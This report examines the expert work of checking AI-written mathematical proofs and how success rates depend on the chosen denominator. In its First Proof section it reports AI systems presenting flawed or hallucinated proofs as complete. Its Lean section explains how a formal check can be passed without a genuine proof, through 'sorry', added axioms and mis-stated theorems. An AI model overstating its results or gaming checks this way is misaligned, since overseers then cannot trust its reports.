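# Expert Checking in AI-Assisted Discovery: How Much Work It Takes, Who Deserves Credit and What It Means for Forecasts

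## What is verification labor, and why is it missing from claims of faster science?

Verification labor is the human work of deciding whether something an AI system produced is correct, answers the question people meant to ask, is new, and matters. AI systems now produce mathematical proofs, biological hypotheses, drug molecules and designs for new materials in large numbers, and experts have to sort the good ones from the bad. Reports that AI makes science faster mostly describe the outputs that passed this check. They rarely mention how many failed or how long the experts spent checking, and without both numbers nobody can work out how much time the AI saved.

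A release from October 2026 shows how wide the gap can be. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, reporting progress on 372 open problems in mathematics. One result was a way to compute the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies, in slightly fewer steps than the method computers have used since the 1960s. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) expected no practical use for that algorithm soon, but thought the release contained the kind of progress that other sciences eventually use.

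OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published results for 372, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). The model may have stopped without a proof on most of the other 3,600 or so, or it may have written thousands of wrong proofs that somebody had to read and reject. Outsiders have little evidence to tell which happened. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, found prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten results. The release also included some wrong proofs. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because a sign error had invalidated the argument in one and a construction on which the other two depended, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

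A *candidate* is a single AI output that somebody puts forward as a possible result, such as a proof, a hypothesis, a molecule or a crystal structure. The *denominator* is the number of problems attempted or candidates produced, against which a project counts its successes. Candidates pass through a *selection funnel*, a series of stages with fewer left after each one. The *discard rate* is the share of candidates that checkers reject at a given stage, and the *yield* is the share they accept, so the two add up to one.

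Checkers sometimes discard good work by mistake, so a high discard rate does not prove that the candidates were bad. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) built an AI filter for fields with more candidates than the available experts can read. They aimed to reject as many invalid solutions as possible while capping the share of valid ones rejected. A discard rate alone does not show how many valid solutions were lost.

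### Four checks

"Checking" covers four jobs that need different skills. In the *correctness check*, experts decide whether the argument or measurement is free of error. In the *fidelity check*, they decide whether the proof or measurement answers the original question as it was meant. In the *novelty check*, they find out whether the result was already known. In the *significance check*, they judge whether a correct and new result matters to its field.

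An invented example shows how an output can pass one check and fail the next. Suppose a list of open problems asks for a large set of whole numbers in which no two members add up to a perfect square. An AI system offers all the numbers that leave remainder 1 when divided by 3. Any two of them add up to a number that leaves remainder 2, and no square does, so the answer is correct. But it fails the fidelity check, because a mathematician who knows the problem's history points out that its author wanted a set containing more than a third of all whole numbers, a condition left out when the list was typed up. The system then finds a denser set that does what the author wanted, but a colleague comes across the same set in a forty-year-old paper. A third attempt gives a set that is correct, faithful and new, but it is no denser than the old one and no specialist has any use for it.

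Computers have taken over checking whether proofs are correct in part of mathematics. Lean is a language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step, and a proof that passes is correct. According to Signal Desk's *'Pure insanity'* (2026), a summary of reporting in The Verge, OpenAI had put 300 of its October results into Lean. But Leech and colleagues noted that, as of October 10, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. That takes a person who knows what the original problems were meant to be.

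Researchers disagree about which check takes the most work. In *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, Ma (2026) argues that it is checking correctness, which Ma calls validity, because a reviewer has to trace long chains of reasoning through evidence, methods and unstated assumptions. Ma argues that a reviewer who knows the field can often form a first opinion of novelty and significance from the abstract. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) ran a Google DeepMind system on 700 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Their longest and most tiring step, however, was finding out whether a solution already existed in the literature and whether it addressed the intended problem.

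Both can be right, because Ma has in mind long papers in a field the reviewer knows, while many of the Erdős problems that the system solved were obscure and had simple solutions, so their proofs were quick to read but precedents were hard to find. A project that reports one figure for "checking time" hides this difference, and the figure will not apply to a field where a different part of checking takes the most work. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026), an account of four attempts at autonomous research, makes a coarser distinction between checking correctness and checking scientific contribution, which at least keeps a valid but pointless result from counting as a full success.

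### Failures that need a reader

Some failures take much more work to check than others. A wrong output looks like a finished result, so somebody must find the flaw in it. A non-answer offers no result, as when the model replies that it could not solve the problem, and checkers can dismiss it at a glance. An abandoned attempt, which stops when the money or time runs out, uses computing but leaves nothing to read.

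Two tests of AI on research mathematics sit at opposite ends of this range. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems 68 Erdős problems that were still open in August 2026, with limits of $300 and 72 hours per problem. Only Lean proofs counted, and a program checked them. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 3 percent and the other four scored zero. More than 300 attempts failed, and no mathematician had to referee any of them. Bloom had done the human work earlier, choosing the problems and reviewing the machine-written Lean statements to make sure they stated the problems correctly.

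First Proof, a project that sets AI systems problems from its contributors' own unpublished research, accepts proofs in ordinary mathematical prose. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, thirty expert referees read 39 submissions for its second round, with two or three referees on each. That comes to between 78 and 117 readings for ten problems, and the organizers would have to repeat the refereeing for every new system.

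The number of failures is a poor measure of the labor unless the report also describes what kind of failures they were. In the project by Feng and colleagues, the system returned possible answers to only 212 of the 700 problems, because its own checker had rejected the rest before any person looked. Counting all 700 as work for the mathematicians would overstate their burden by a factor of three.

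### One funnel, several success rates

The choice of denominator can greatly change a project's apparent success rate. A hypothetical project gives an AI system 200 problems. The system returns 80 candidates and no answer to the other 120. Experts then run the four checks in order.

| Stage | Number left | Discard rate at this stage | Final 4 results as a share of this row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 200 | none yet | 2% |
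| Candidates returned | 80 | none (120 non-answers) | 5% |
| After the correctness check | 20 | 75% of 80 | 20% |
| After the fidelity check | 10 | 50% of 20 | 40% |
| After the novelty check | 5 | 50% of 10 | 80% |
| After the significance check | 4 | 20% of 5 | 100% |

The project could truthfully report either that 80 percent of its new results were significant or that 2 percent of its attempts produced a significant result. It could also count every correct solution and report 20 from 200 problems, a rate of 10 percent, although ten of those solutions answer unintended versions of the problems and five had already been published.

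The success rate for the October release also depends on the denominator. By Leech and colleagues' count, OpenAI claimed full solutions for 63 percent of the 372 problems. These full solutions make up about 6 percent of the 4,000 problems that the model received, or about 9 percent with partial results included. The 42 percent with a Lean proof is a share of manuscripts, so it is not directly comparable with the 63 percent. Leech and colleagues rightly call even the lower rate "insanely impressive" for problems of this kind. But a planner who wants to know how many open problems to give the model for each one solved needs the 6 percent figure.

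One remedy is to have someone else fix the denominator, the set of problems to be attempted, in advance. The research group Epoch AI maintains a curated set of unsolved problems partly for this purpose, and its *About FrontierMath* sorts them into tiers of significance. In February 2026 OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten problems from First Proof's earlier round. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that correctness there is hard to establish without expert review. A fixed list still reflects its author's taste. Bloom picked the Erdős problems that looked hardest and most interesting, so a score of 3 percent on them does not measure performance on the easier ones.

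### Why the work goes unreported

Failed attempts seldom become papers, as the mathematician Terence Tao said in a July 2026 lecture that he turned into the essay *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026). Adamczewski and Bloom quote his remark and call the announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator" because failures go unannounced. In an earlier post, Tao explained that a person or company whose AI gets nowhere on a problem gains little by reporting it, and that such reports spread less on social media anyway. In early 2026, while a solution by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro was drawing attention, a new database of attempts on Erdős problems showed a success rate of one to two percent, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*. Systems have improved enormously since, so the figure now shows only how misleading the publicity was at the time.

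Companies also choose what to announce. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from August 2026, presents "a selection of ten results" and puts the cost of the computing needed to find the solutions at roughly $2,000. It does not report how many problems OpenAI tried. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many problems it had spent the same amount on without finding a solution. An expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *OpenAI announces the results of ten mathematical research problems* compared this to a lottery winner who mentions the 20 euros paid for the winning ticket but not the 5,000 spent on all the tickets. The failed attempts do not make the proofs less valuable, as the expert acknowledged, but they add to the cost of finding them.

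The people who check are often invisible too. OpenAI's staff helped to prepare the August manuscripts and took responsibility for their correctness, but the announcement doesn't name them or give their hours. Outside mathematicians then checked the nearly 250-page paper again and, as Scientific American reported, complained that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent literature without properly citing them. The $2,000 doesn't cover any of this novelty check. Feng and colleagues also sent their solutions privately to outside experts, whose knowledge of the literature lowered the count of successes. In October the work of checking nearly 400 results fell, in the words of Signal Desk, "on everyone else".

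Much of the remaining work is too small and scattered for anyone to record, such as the ten minutes someone spends looking for an article that turns out not to exist. *How to Craft the Right Language AI Policy For Your Research Group* (2026) calls this "invisible labor": a person has to catch each invented citation, subtly flawed derivation or wrong line of code, and a laboratory that celebrates its new productivity without assigning this job only hides the work. Drug-development researchers interviewed for *Making Sense of Animal-to-Human Drug Development Evidence* (2026) had come across fabricated publications and inaccurate summaries, and checked AI outputs against the original papers. One gave up using AI to find literature.

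In January 2026, Feng and colleagues discussed the common claim that AI is "accelerating science" and wrote that "the evidence presented in its favor often has a one-sided nature". People support the claim with cases where AI did a task faster than a human would have, but they leave out the time that experts spend checking material that turns out to be wrong, debugging subtle errors that the AI introduced, and searching the literature for work that it may have reproduced without credit. The criticism deserves some weight because the project's leaders work at Google DeepMind, which built the system and had every reason to show only its successes. However, the team was criticizing how people argue for the claim. They did not measure a slowdown or take a position on whether the claim is true, and they expected the balance to improve.

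### Human research has a funnel too

Mathematicians spend months on ideas that fail and referees turn down papers, but nobody publishes a count of all the attempts in a career. The published literature also contains errors. Castillo-Ramirez (2026), in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, used AI to check a few dozen published papers. The AI flagged mistakes in five, and all five were real. Tim Gehrunger of ETH Zurich and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol search for counterexamples to the main theorems of recent preprints. Gehrunger writes in Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026) that the model reported major errors in about 6 percent of 656 papers from January 2025 to July 2026, and in 1.5 percent of 137 papers from the next two months. Gehrunger thinks the rate probably fell because authors had begun to run such checks themselves before posting. Another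 possibility is that more of the later papers were partly written by AI, with errors that are harder for a model to spot.

That 6 percent shouldn't be compared with the discard rate of raw AI candidates, because mathematicians screen their own work before posting a paper, while a candidate may not have been read by anyone. A mathematician's rough drafts would be a fairer comparison, but nobody counts those.

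One real difference, though, is that an AI system's dead ends can take up the time of people who had no part in producing them. A person who has a bad idea usually discovers this alone, on their own time, and the effort of writing a plausible paper used to deter people from submitting weak ones. Ma argues that AI has removed much of this filter without making verification comparably easier, and that each new reader who wants to check a paper has to repeat the work.

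A fair comparison of research with and without AI counts the time spent on failures and checking in both cases. The *net speed-up* is the expert time per accepted result without AI, divided by the expert time per accepted result with it. Some work takes as long with AI as it did before. Cory-Wright points out in *Science's biggest AI challenge isn't discovery* that laboratory experiments, clinical trials and peer review cannot easily grow at the pace of AI-generated ideas. The *unaccelerated share* is the fraction of a research process's pre-AI time that went to work AI does not make faster.

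## How many AI-written proofs did mathematicians have to discard?

In December 2025 Google DeepMind ran an AI system on hundreds of open problems, and mathematicians graded 200 of its answers and rejected 187. In a smaller test in October 2026, referees rejected three of ten proofs by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and one of ten by a system built largely on that model. AI-written proofs improved a great deal in those ten months, but the improvement is hard to quantify because the problems and the grading changed along with the models, and because two of the most celebrated announcements of 2026 included no count of failures.

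### From 700 problems to five new solutions

The DeepMind system was Aletheia, a research agent built on Google's Gemini Deep Think model. From December 2 to 9, 2025, Feng and colleagues ran it on the 700 problems still marked "open" in mathematician Thomas Bloom's database of Erdős problems. Its built-in verifier, an AI component that judges proofs written in ordinary mathematical language, left 212 responses for people to read. The team needed this filter because it had too few experts to read an answer to every problem. Feng and colleagues report no grades for the other 488, so the number of good proofs the verifier rejected is unknown.

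People then read the 212 responses in two passes. Most of the first readers were not experts in the fields concerned, so they worked quickly, accepted some misjudgments and narrowed the responses to 27. A smaller group of specialists studied those closely and asked outsiders for help when a proof was right but might not be new. Twelve of the 212 responses were too ambiguous to grade, for example because the question was open-ended. Of the remaining 200, the mathematicians judged 137 fundamentally flawed and 63 technically correct. Only 13 of the 63 answered the question Erdős had meant to ask.

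The specialists closely read only the 27 shortlisted answers, so at least 36 of the 63 correct answers were left out. Presumably the first readers could already see that many of these answered a trivial version of the problem.

| Denominator | The 13 that answered the intended question | The 5 that also seemed new |
|---|---|---|
| 700 problems attempted | 1.9% | 0.7% |
| 200 responses that people could grade | 6.5% | 2.5% |
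| 63 technically correct responses | 20.6% | 7.9% |

A mathematician reading such a system's output could expect about one useful answer in fifteen (second row). Readers discarded 68.5 percent of the gradable answers because they were wrong, and then 79 percent of the correct ones, or 50 proofs, because they solved the wrong problem (third row). These proofs were valid for the statement as Aletheia had read it, so a computer check of their logic would not have caught the mistake.

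For five of the 13, Aletheia found an already published solution. For three more, it worked out its own solution, but the team later found an older one. The other five results appeared to be new, though three of them settled only part of a problem. The team's experts thought none of the five amounted to a research paper, and they put some at the level of exercises for graduate students. The result on Problem 1051 did lead to a paper after mathematicians and AI systems generalized it together.

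### Why the search for precedents took longest

Checking a short proof ends at the first fatal error or the last line, but a search for earlier solutions has no clear end, because failing to find a paper does not show that none exists. An earlier author might also have solved an Erdős problem without knowing it, and so without using any of the words a searcher would try. The answer to Problem 1089 was in an offhand remark in a 1981 paper, whose authors seem not to have noticed that they had answered Erdős's question. Problem 397 was a variant of a question from China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

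The team also had to work out what each question meant. Aletheia did not have the definitions given on Bloom's site, so it often interpreted technical terms in valid but unintended ways. Other statements had lost a condition when someone copied them out. For Problem 75, the database matched Erdős's 1995 paper exactly, but Erdős's own wording was flawed, and the team learned this only by consulting outside experts. The count of apparently new solutions fell from nine to five because of what the team and its outside readers found in the literature, not because anyone found a mathematical error. Feng and colleagues treat even the five as an upper limit, since an older solution may still turn up.

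Two months before the Aletheia run, OpenAI had announced results without doing this search properly. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then its vice president of science, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems, but the model had found existing papers that Bloom did not know about (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Bloom called the claim "a dramatic misrepresentation", and Weil deleted the post.

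The mistake was easy to make because "open" on Bloom's site means roughly that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a solution and did not find one. According to Quanta Magazine, 111 problems on the site went from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025, and some of those solutions were years old. None of GPT-5's ten results was a new proof, but they were valuable as a literature search, because searching the literature later took the DeepMind team more time than any other task.

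### Tests on unpublished problems

*First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) avoids much of this search by using problems whose solutions exist but have never been public. For the first round, in February 2026, the organizers posted ten questions from their own research and kept the answers encrypted for a short time. Anyone could take part, and nobody formally graded the entries. In the organizers' own trials, AI systems including GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think confidently produced proofs for all ten problems, but only two held up under expert review, according to The Sociable. Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences reports that the organizers found some outside entries nearly impossible to vet and could not always tell how much of the work a person had done.

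Such a count can be uncertain, as OpenAI's entry shows. The company published attempts at all ten problems on February 14, and six days later said that at least five had a high chance of being correct. It had also thought its answer to Problem 2 was probably right, but changed its mind after reading the organizers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis. It neither endorsed nor withdrew the remaining four attempts. The model had also written more than the ten published attempts. Staff sometimes suggested that it retry a promising strategy, asked it to expand proofs after experts had commented, and for some problems chose the best of a few attempts. "Five of ten" is a count of problems, and the number of proofs that OpenAI's staff read and dropped remains unknown.

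The organizers made the second round, in June 2026, a formal test. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes ten new problems with known proofs of at most eight pages. The contributors had first tried the problems on several public models with a 30-minute limit, and the models had solved none of the ten that made the final list. The organizers then ran four AI systems themselves, giving each system a single attempt and 24 hours, and replaced the systems' names with animal names before the referees saw the solutions.

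Referees could call a solution essentially flawless, ask for minor or major revisions, or reject it. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. The organizers counted an error as minor if the referee was confident that a mathematician in the field could fix it and that nobody would need to review the correction.

In their final decisions, the editors passed 17 of the 39 submissions, or 44 percent, judged that three needed major revisions and rejected 19. Six of the passes came from ProofCouncil, a system built by a team at ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, five from ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and five from a system built at the University of California, Los Angeles. One came from Princeton's system, in a run that software faults had partly corrupted. Excluding Princeton's submissions, 16 of 29 passed, or 55 percent.

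In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao sums up the round more flatteringly by noting that seven of the ten problems received at least one passing solution. Both figures are accurate, but his does not measure the checking needed to find those solutions. A mathematician with four submissions and no referee reports does not know which to trust, and has to keep reading until they find a good one.

Some bad submissions were easy to dismiss. On a problem about random differential equations, Princeton's system presented its answer as partial. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro presented its proof of the same result as complete, but it cited a theorem as holding everywhere when it holds only almost everywhere, an error that a non-expert would have struggled to pinpoint. On another problem, ChatGPT cited an earlier paper for a theorem that the paper does not contain, and then, in one referee's words, "trivially deduced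 the desired theorem from the one it hallucinated".

A nearly correct proof could take up even more of the referees' time. ProofCouncil's solution to Problem 8 relied on a "fact" that is not in the literature. The referees thought it was probably true and spent a lot of time thinking about how to prove it, but the editors still rejected the submission. The referee reports also say that the AI systems often wrote out routine steps in meticulous detail and hurried past the hardest one, so a reader who judged a proof by its general level of care would be misled.

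How long a problem had taken people was a poor guide to whether AI could solve it. Joshua Greene and Duncan McCoy put four to five months of serious effort into the work behind Problem 6, yet both systems that seriously attempted it produced essentially flawless proofs. Larry Guth needed about two weeks for Problem 4, at a third of his working time, but no system made substantial progress on it. Nobody could have predicted the number of discarded proofs from the contributors' estimates of difficulty.

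For the third round, in October 2026, the organizers changed the scoring to discourage wrong answers. Wrong proofs could now score below zero, while a blank or openly partial answer scored zero for correctness. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) says this makes the burden of reading an incorrect proof part of the evaluation.

ProofCouncil solved nine of the ten problems and GPT-6 Astra solved seven, according to First Proof (2026). *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that MerLean solved four, Anthropic's Siege solved three, and Humanize, which runs on the open-weight model Kimi K3, solved none. Siege withheld an answer on five problems and solved three of the five it submitted, so its referees had only two failed proofs to read. Every one of Humanize's submissions contained major errors.

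### Correct answers to easier questions

First Proof's contributors know that each problem has a fairly short proof, but researchers who bring their own unsolved questions to an AI system don't know whether their questions have one. In *ProofCouncil*, Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues (2026) collected 30 open problems, mainly from mathematicians at ETH Zurich, and sent each output back to the person who had posed the problem. In the version they tested, one AI agent writes a proof and another criticizes it over repeated rounds. Once the critic approves the proof, a new copy of the critic that has not seen the earlier discussion must approve it too.

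By July 2026 the team had 21 replies. The researchers judged five outputs to be complete solutions and two more to be promising but not yet fully verified. Eight contained useful partial progress, four had no apparent errors but made little progress, and two were correct solutions to easier versions of the problem. Excluding the nine unanswered cases, the share of complete solutions is 5 of 21, or 24 percent, and it would rise to 33 percent if both promising outputs prove to be complete solutions.

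No reviewer reported a false proof among the outputs that claimed to solve the stated problem, whereas Aletheia produced 137 flawed answers. The critic had presumably caught many errors before a person saw them, and the system could submit an unfinished attempt without calling it a proof. But the critic interprets the problem the same way as the author does, so it is unlikely to notice when both have misunderstood it. The two easier readings got past the critic for that reason, and only the people who had posed the questions spotted them.

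The critic also made mistakes. In First Proof's second round, it approved the faulty solution to Problem 8 and rejected every draft of a solution to Problem 3 that the referees later passed. On Problem 10, the long-running critic accepted drafts seven times, but a fresh critic rejected all of them. The human referees agreed that this proof was incomplete.

The system cost about $213 for each of the researchers' problems and about $350 per problem in First Proof. At $213 each, the 30 attempts cost roughly $6,400, or about $1,300 for each solution confirmed as complete. The estimated cost per solution will fall if more outputs prove correct. It excludes the time of the 21 researchers who wrote reviews, which the paper does not report.

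### The unit distance disproof

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved a famous conjecture by Paul Erdős. The conjecture is about the unit distance problem, which is to find how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős showed in 1946 that a suitably scaled square grid gives slightly more than *n* such pairs. He conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for any fixed ε greater than zero, the number of pairs stays below *n* to the power 1 + ε once *n* is large enough.

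The model's counterexample generalizes Erdős's grid. The points of the grid correspond to the complex numbers *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are integers, and the model replaced these with richer number systems. Adding a number of absolute value 1 to a point moves it one unit, onto another point of the system, so systems with more such numbers give more unit distances. The model used increasingly complicated number systems while keeping the points within a fixed bound. This made the number of unit distances per point grow as a fixed power of *n*, contradicting the conjecture.

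OpenAI asked Daniel Litt, who knew the relevant number theory, to check the proof, and he was soon convinced. Litt and eight other mathematicians then rewrote the argument in a shorter and somewhat more general form in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). The model's proof controlled how several prime numbers factor in its number systems, but Will Sawin saw after reading it that one prime was enough. The group also traced the main ideas to earlier papers that the model's write-up had not properly credited. With explicit numbers, their version gives an exponent only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸ above 1. Sawin soon raised the exponent to about 1.014 (Senger, 2026, *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem*). *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a Lean proof of the result that takes two older theorems as given.

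Victor Wang, one of the nine, thought the checking went fairly smoothly because the whole argument fits into a few pages. With a longer proof, people might have been less willing to spend time on the details. Melanie Matchett Wood believes the same experts would have found a counterexample if they had spent as long looking for one as they spent reading and thinking about the AI's proof. Wood is judging in hindsight, however, and another member of the group, Jacob Tsimerman, had briefly tried to build a counterexample and failed. Wood also acknowledges that without the AI's claim nobody would have had a reason to assemble the group. If Wood is right, the experts' work on this proof was comparable to the work of discovering it.

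The disproof provides no discard rate. Wood pointed out that the result "does not show us all the times AI has claimed" a proof and been wrong. Litt noted that the best autonomous AI mathematics so far had come from going through whole lists of problems and solving some of them. OpenAI found this proof while evaluating a model on open problems, so there were presumably other attempts.

### Why 372 out of 4,000 is not a discard rate

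On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published results for 372 of about 4,000 problems, or 9.3 percent. These figures count problems, so they don't show what share of candidate proofs mathematicians discarded. People may have read several wrong proofs for one of the remaining problems and none for another.

The 372 figure counts the problems on which OpenAI thought it had something worth publishing, not accepted results, and by Leech and colleagues' count 27 percent of the groups settle only special cases. Calculating a discard rate would require the number of candidate proofs from all 4,000 problems, the number that people read, and their reasons for rejecting the ones that failed. Outsiders cannot reconstruct this information by running the model themselves. According to TechSpot, an advisory group of mathematicians had asked AI developers to stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models,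 and OpenAI declined.

After publishing the collection, OpenAI had withdrawn three manuscripts over a sign error and repaired fourteen others by October 10. Leech and colleagues consider repairs on that scale normal for frontier mathematics. The withdrawals amount to 0.4 percent of the 722 manuscripts, but readers had had only four days with the collection. That figure is therefore a minimum, and it won't be a useful estimate of the error rate until people have read most of the manuscripts.

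The amount of checking before publication varied widely from result to result. OpenAI warned in its notes to the collection that results without a Lean proof might contain errors (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*). Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, surveyed 38 of the most prominent groups and initially listed 19 as having a Lean proof of the main result. None of the manuscripts had been peer reviewed, and OpenAI's catalogue of the Lean proofs listed their review status as "unchecked". Some manuscripts are 170 to 200 pages long, whereas the unit distance proof was easy to check because it took only a few pages. Xie had an AI read each group first, partly to help specialists decide where to start.

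Many AI proofs are therefore neither accepted nor discarded. Tao described the same backlog on a smaller scale in August 2026. The Erdős database had dozens of AI-generated proofs, many of them probably correct, but a substantial number had no expert volunteer to check them yet. Some of the submitters had said they were not qualified to check the proofs themselves. If a project leaves such proofs out of its count, its discard rate will cover only the proofs that experts found worth reading.

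### How the yield changed over the year

| When | System | Problems | Accepted | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Aletheia | Open Erdős problems | 13 of 200 | The project's mathematicians, with outside experts |
| February 2026 | Public models, including GPT-5.2 Pro | First Proof, first round | 2 of 10 | Experts, informally |
| June 2026 | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | First Proof, second round | 5 of 10 | Two or three blind referees |
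| June 2026 | ProofCouncil | First Proof, second round | 6 of 9 | Two or three blind referees |
| Reported July 2026 | ProofCouncil | Researchers' open problems | 5 of 21, with 2 pending | The people who posed them |
| October 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | First Proof, third round | 7 of 10 | Two or three blind referees, new scoring |
| October 2026 | ProofCouncil | First Proof, third round | 9 of 10 | Two or three blind referees, new scoring |

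The three rounds of First Proof show the trend best. Over eight months, public models went from two acceptable solutions out of ten to five and then seven, even though the maximum length of the known proofs rose from five pages to eight and then twelve. The cost of running OpenAI's model on all ten problems fell from $117 in the second round to $36 in the third. Easier problems or more lenient referees are unlikely to explain all of this.

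The size of the gain is much less certain. *From Solvers to Research* advises against pooling the second and third rounds into one success rate, because both the problems and the scoring changed. Ten problems is also a very small sample. Even if they were drawn at random from some larger set, a score of 7 out of 10 would be compatible with a true success rate of about 35 to 93 percent, and 5 out of 10 with about 19 to 81 percent. But the problems were not drawn at random. Before the second round, the organizers dropped one problem because a model had immediately reduced it to a known result, and this kind of screening lowers the scores of later models.

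ProofCouncil's results show how much success rates depend on the choice of problems. With largely the same design and the same generation of models, its solutions passed on six of nine First Proof problems, but it completely solved only five of 21 problems that researchers had sent in. First Proof problems have known proofs of limited length, while a question that a researcher has failed to answer may need a far longer proof or a new idea. OpenAI's own figures also depend on the choice of problems. Leech and colleagues point out that 372 of 4,000 is well below the 45 percent in an earlier OpenAI announcement, but the drop does not mean that the model got worse unless the two sets of problems were equally hard.

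The results also depend on the grading standard. Aletheia's 6.5 percent would have been 31.5 percent if the DeepMind team had required only technical correctness, while First Proof's referees could pass a solution that did not credit the paper it followed. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* has results for another system on the third-round problems, but a language model compared the answers with the published ones and nobody refereed the proofs, so those scores do not belong in the table.

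GPT-6 Astra has the widest gap between its two scores. It solved 70 percent of the third-round problems in October 2026 but scored 3 percent on Bloom's selection of hard Erdős problems.

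## Can machines take over the checking of proofs?

Programs now need almost no human help to check whether a proof is correct, provided it is written in Lean. In November 2026 they checked a 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a day. The fidelity check, which decides whether the formal statement means what people intended, is harder to automate. AI has become good at finding mistakes in formal statements, including some that experts had missed, but people still make the final decision. Their workload depends largely on whether mathematicians had agreed on a formal version of the question before the proof appeared.

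### How Lean checks a proof

A Lean file contains a statement and a proof of it. Nobody has to trust whoever wrote the proof, because a small program called the kernel checks every step against a fixed set of logical rules. In their MIT lecture notes, *Lean*, Freer and Subramanian (2026) call this design a natural fit for AI. The AI can make wild guesses because only the kernel has to be reliable.

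Lean treats a lemma as a function from proofs to proofs. A lemma about finite groups, for example, takes a proof that a group is finite and returns a proof that the group has another property. If an author applies the lemma without supplying that proof, or supplies one about a different group, Lean's kernel rejects the file. If the kernel accepts every step, the result is a proof of the exact statement at the top of the file.

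An author can still cheat in Lean by using the keyword "sorry", which lets a file compile with a gap in the proof, or by assuming the hard part as an extra axiom. A standard command exposes both by listing every assumption a theorem depends on. Careful projects allow only Lean's three standard axioms.

Lean's kernel is itself a program, and AI agents found bugs in it in the summer of 2026. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), explains that users can now recheck a proof with four additional kernels, which helps because different programs are unlikely to share the same bug. Anthropic's Claude, supervised by the programmer Joachim Breitner, wrote one of these kernels, con-leche, and a proof that the kernel's checking method is consistent. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports never having seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being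 asked to.

Running the check can take a powerful computer. When Anthropic asked the mathematician Kevin Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He declined to vouch for the proof until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, as he recalls in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

### A correct proof of the wrong statement

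The kernel cannot check whether a statement means what its author intended. The twin prime conjecture, for example, is that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by exactly 2, as 11 and 13 do. Someone might write it in Lean as the claim that for every natural number *N* there are two different primes *p* and *q*, both larger than *N*, for which (*q* − *p*)² is at most 4. In ordinary arithmetic, this is correct. Two different primes above 2 are both odd, so they differ by at least 2, and if the square of the difference is at most 4, they differ by exactly 2.

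In Lean, however, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0, because natural numbers can't be negative. An AI can therefore choose any prime *q* above *N* and any prime *p* above *q*. For *N* = 100, it could take *q* = 101 and *p* = 1,009. Lean computes *q* − *p* as 0, and the square of 0 is at most 4, which completes the proof. Every step is valid, but the theorem now amounts to Euclid's result that there are infinitely many primes. Adding the condition *p* < *q* would repair the statement, but someone has to read it to notice that the condition is missing.

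A mistranslation can also turn a true theorem into a false statement. Buzzard gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that doesn't exclude 0, which Lean counts as a natural number. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, an AI could "disprove" the theorem in one step. The pseudonymous Sonny, in *What “Lean-Verified” Means, and What It Does Not*, built seven tiny test files, five of which appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5. Three of the seven passed every kernel by using tricks with definitions, which can be caught only by reading the definitions.

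Any mathematician who knows Lean could spot Buzzard's error in a moment. Errors in modern research are harder to spot because the definitions behind a single statement can run to thousands of lines. A proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture relied on more than 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib, Lean's shared library of carefully reviewed mathematics. A company called Axiom proved the classification of finite simple groups in Lean, and its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully. He thought the best evidence for the statement's correctness was that Axiom's system had managed to prove it. That is reasonable for a classification, where a wrong definition would probably make the theorem false. But a successful proof doesn't rule out mistakes that make a theorem easier to prove, as in the twin prime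 example.

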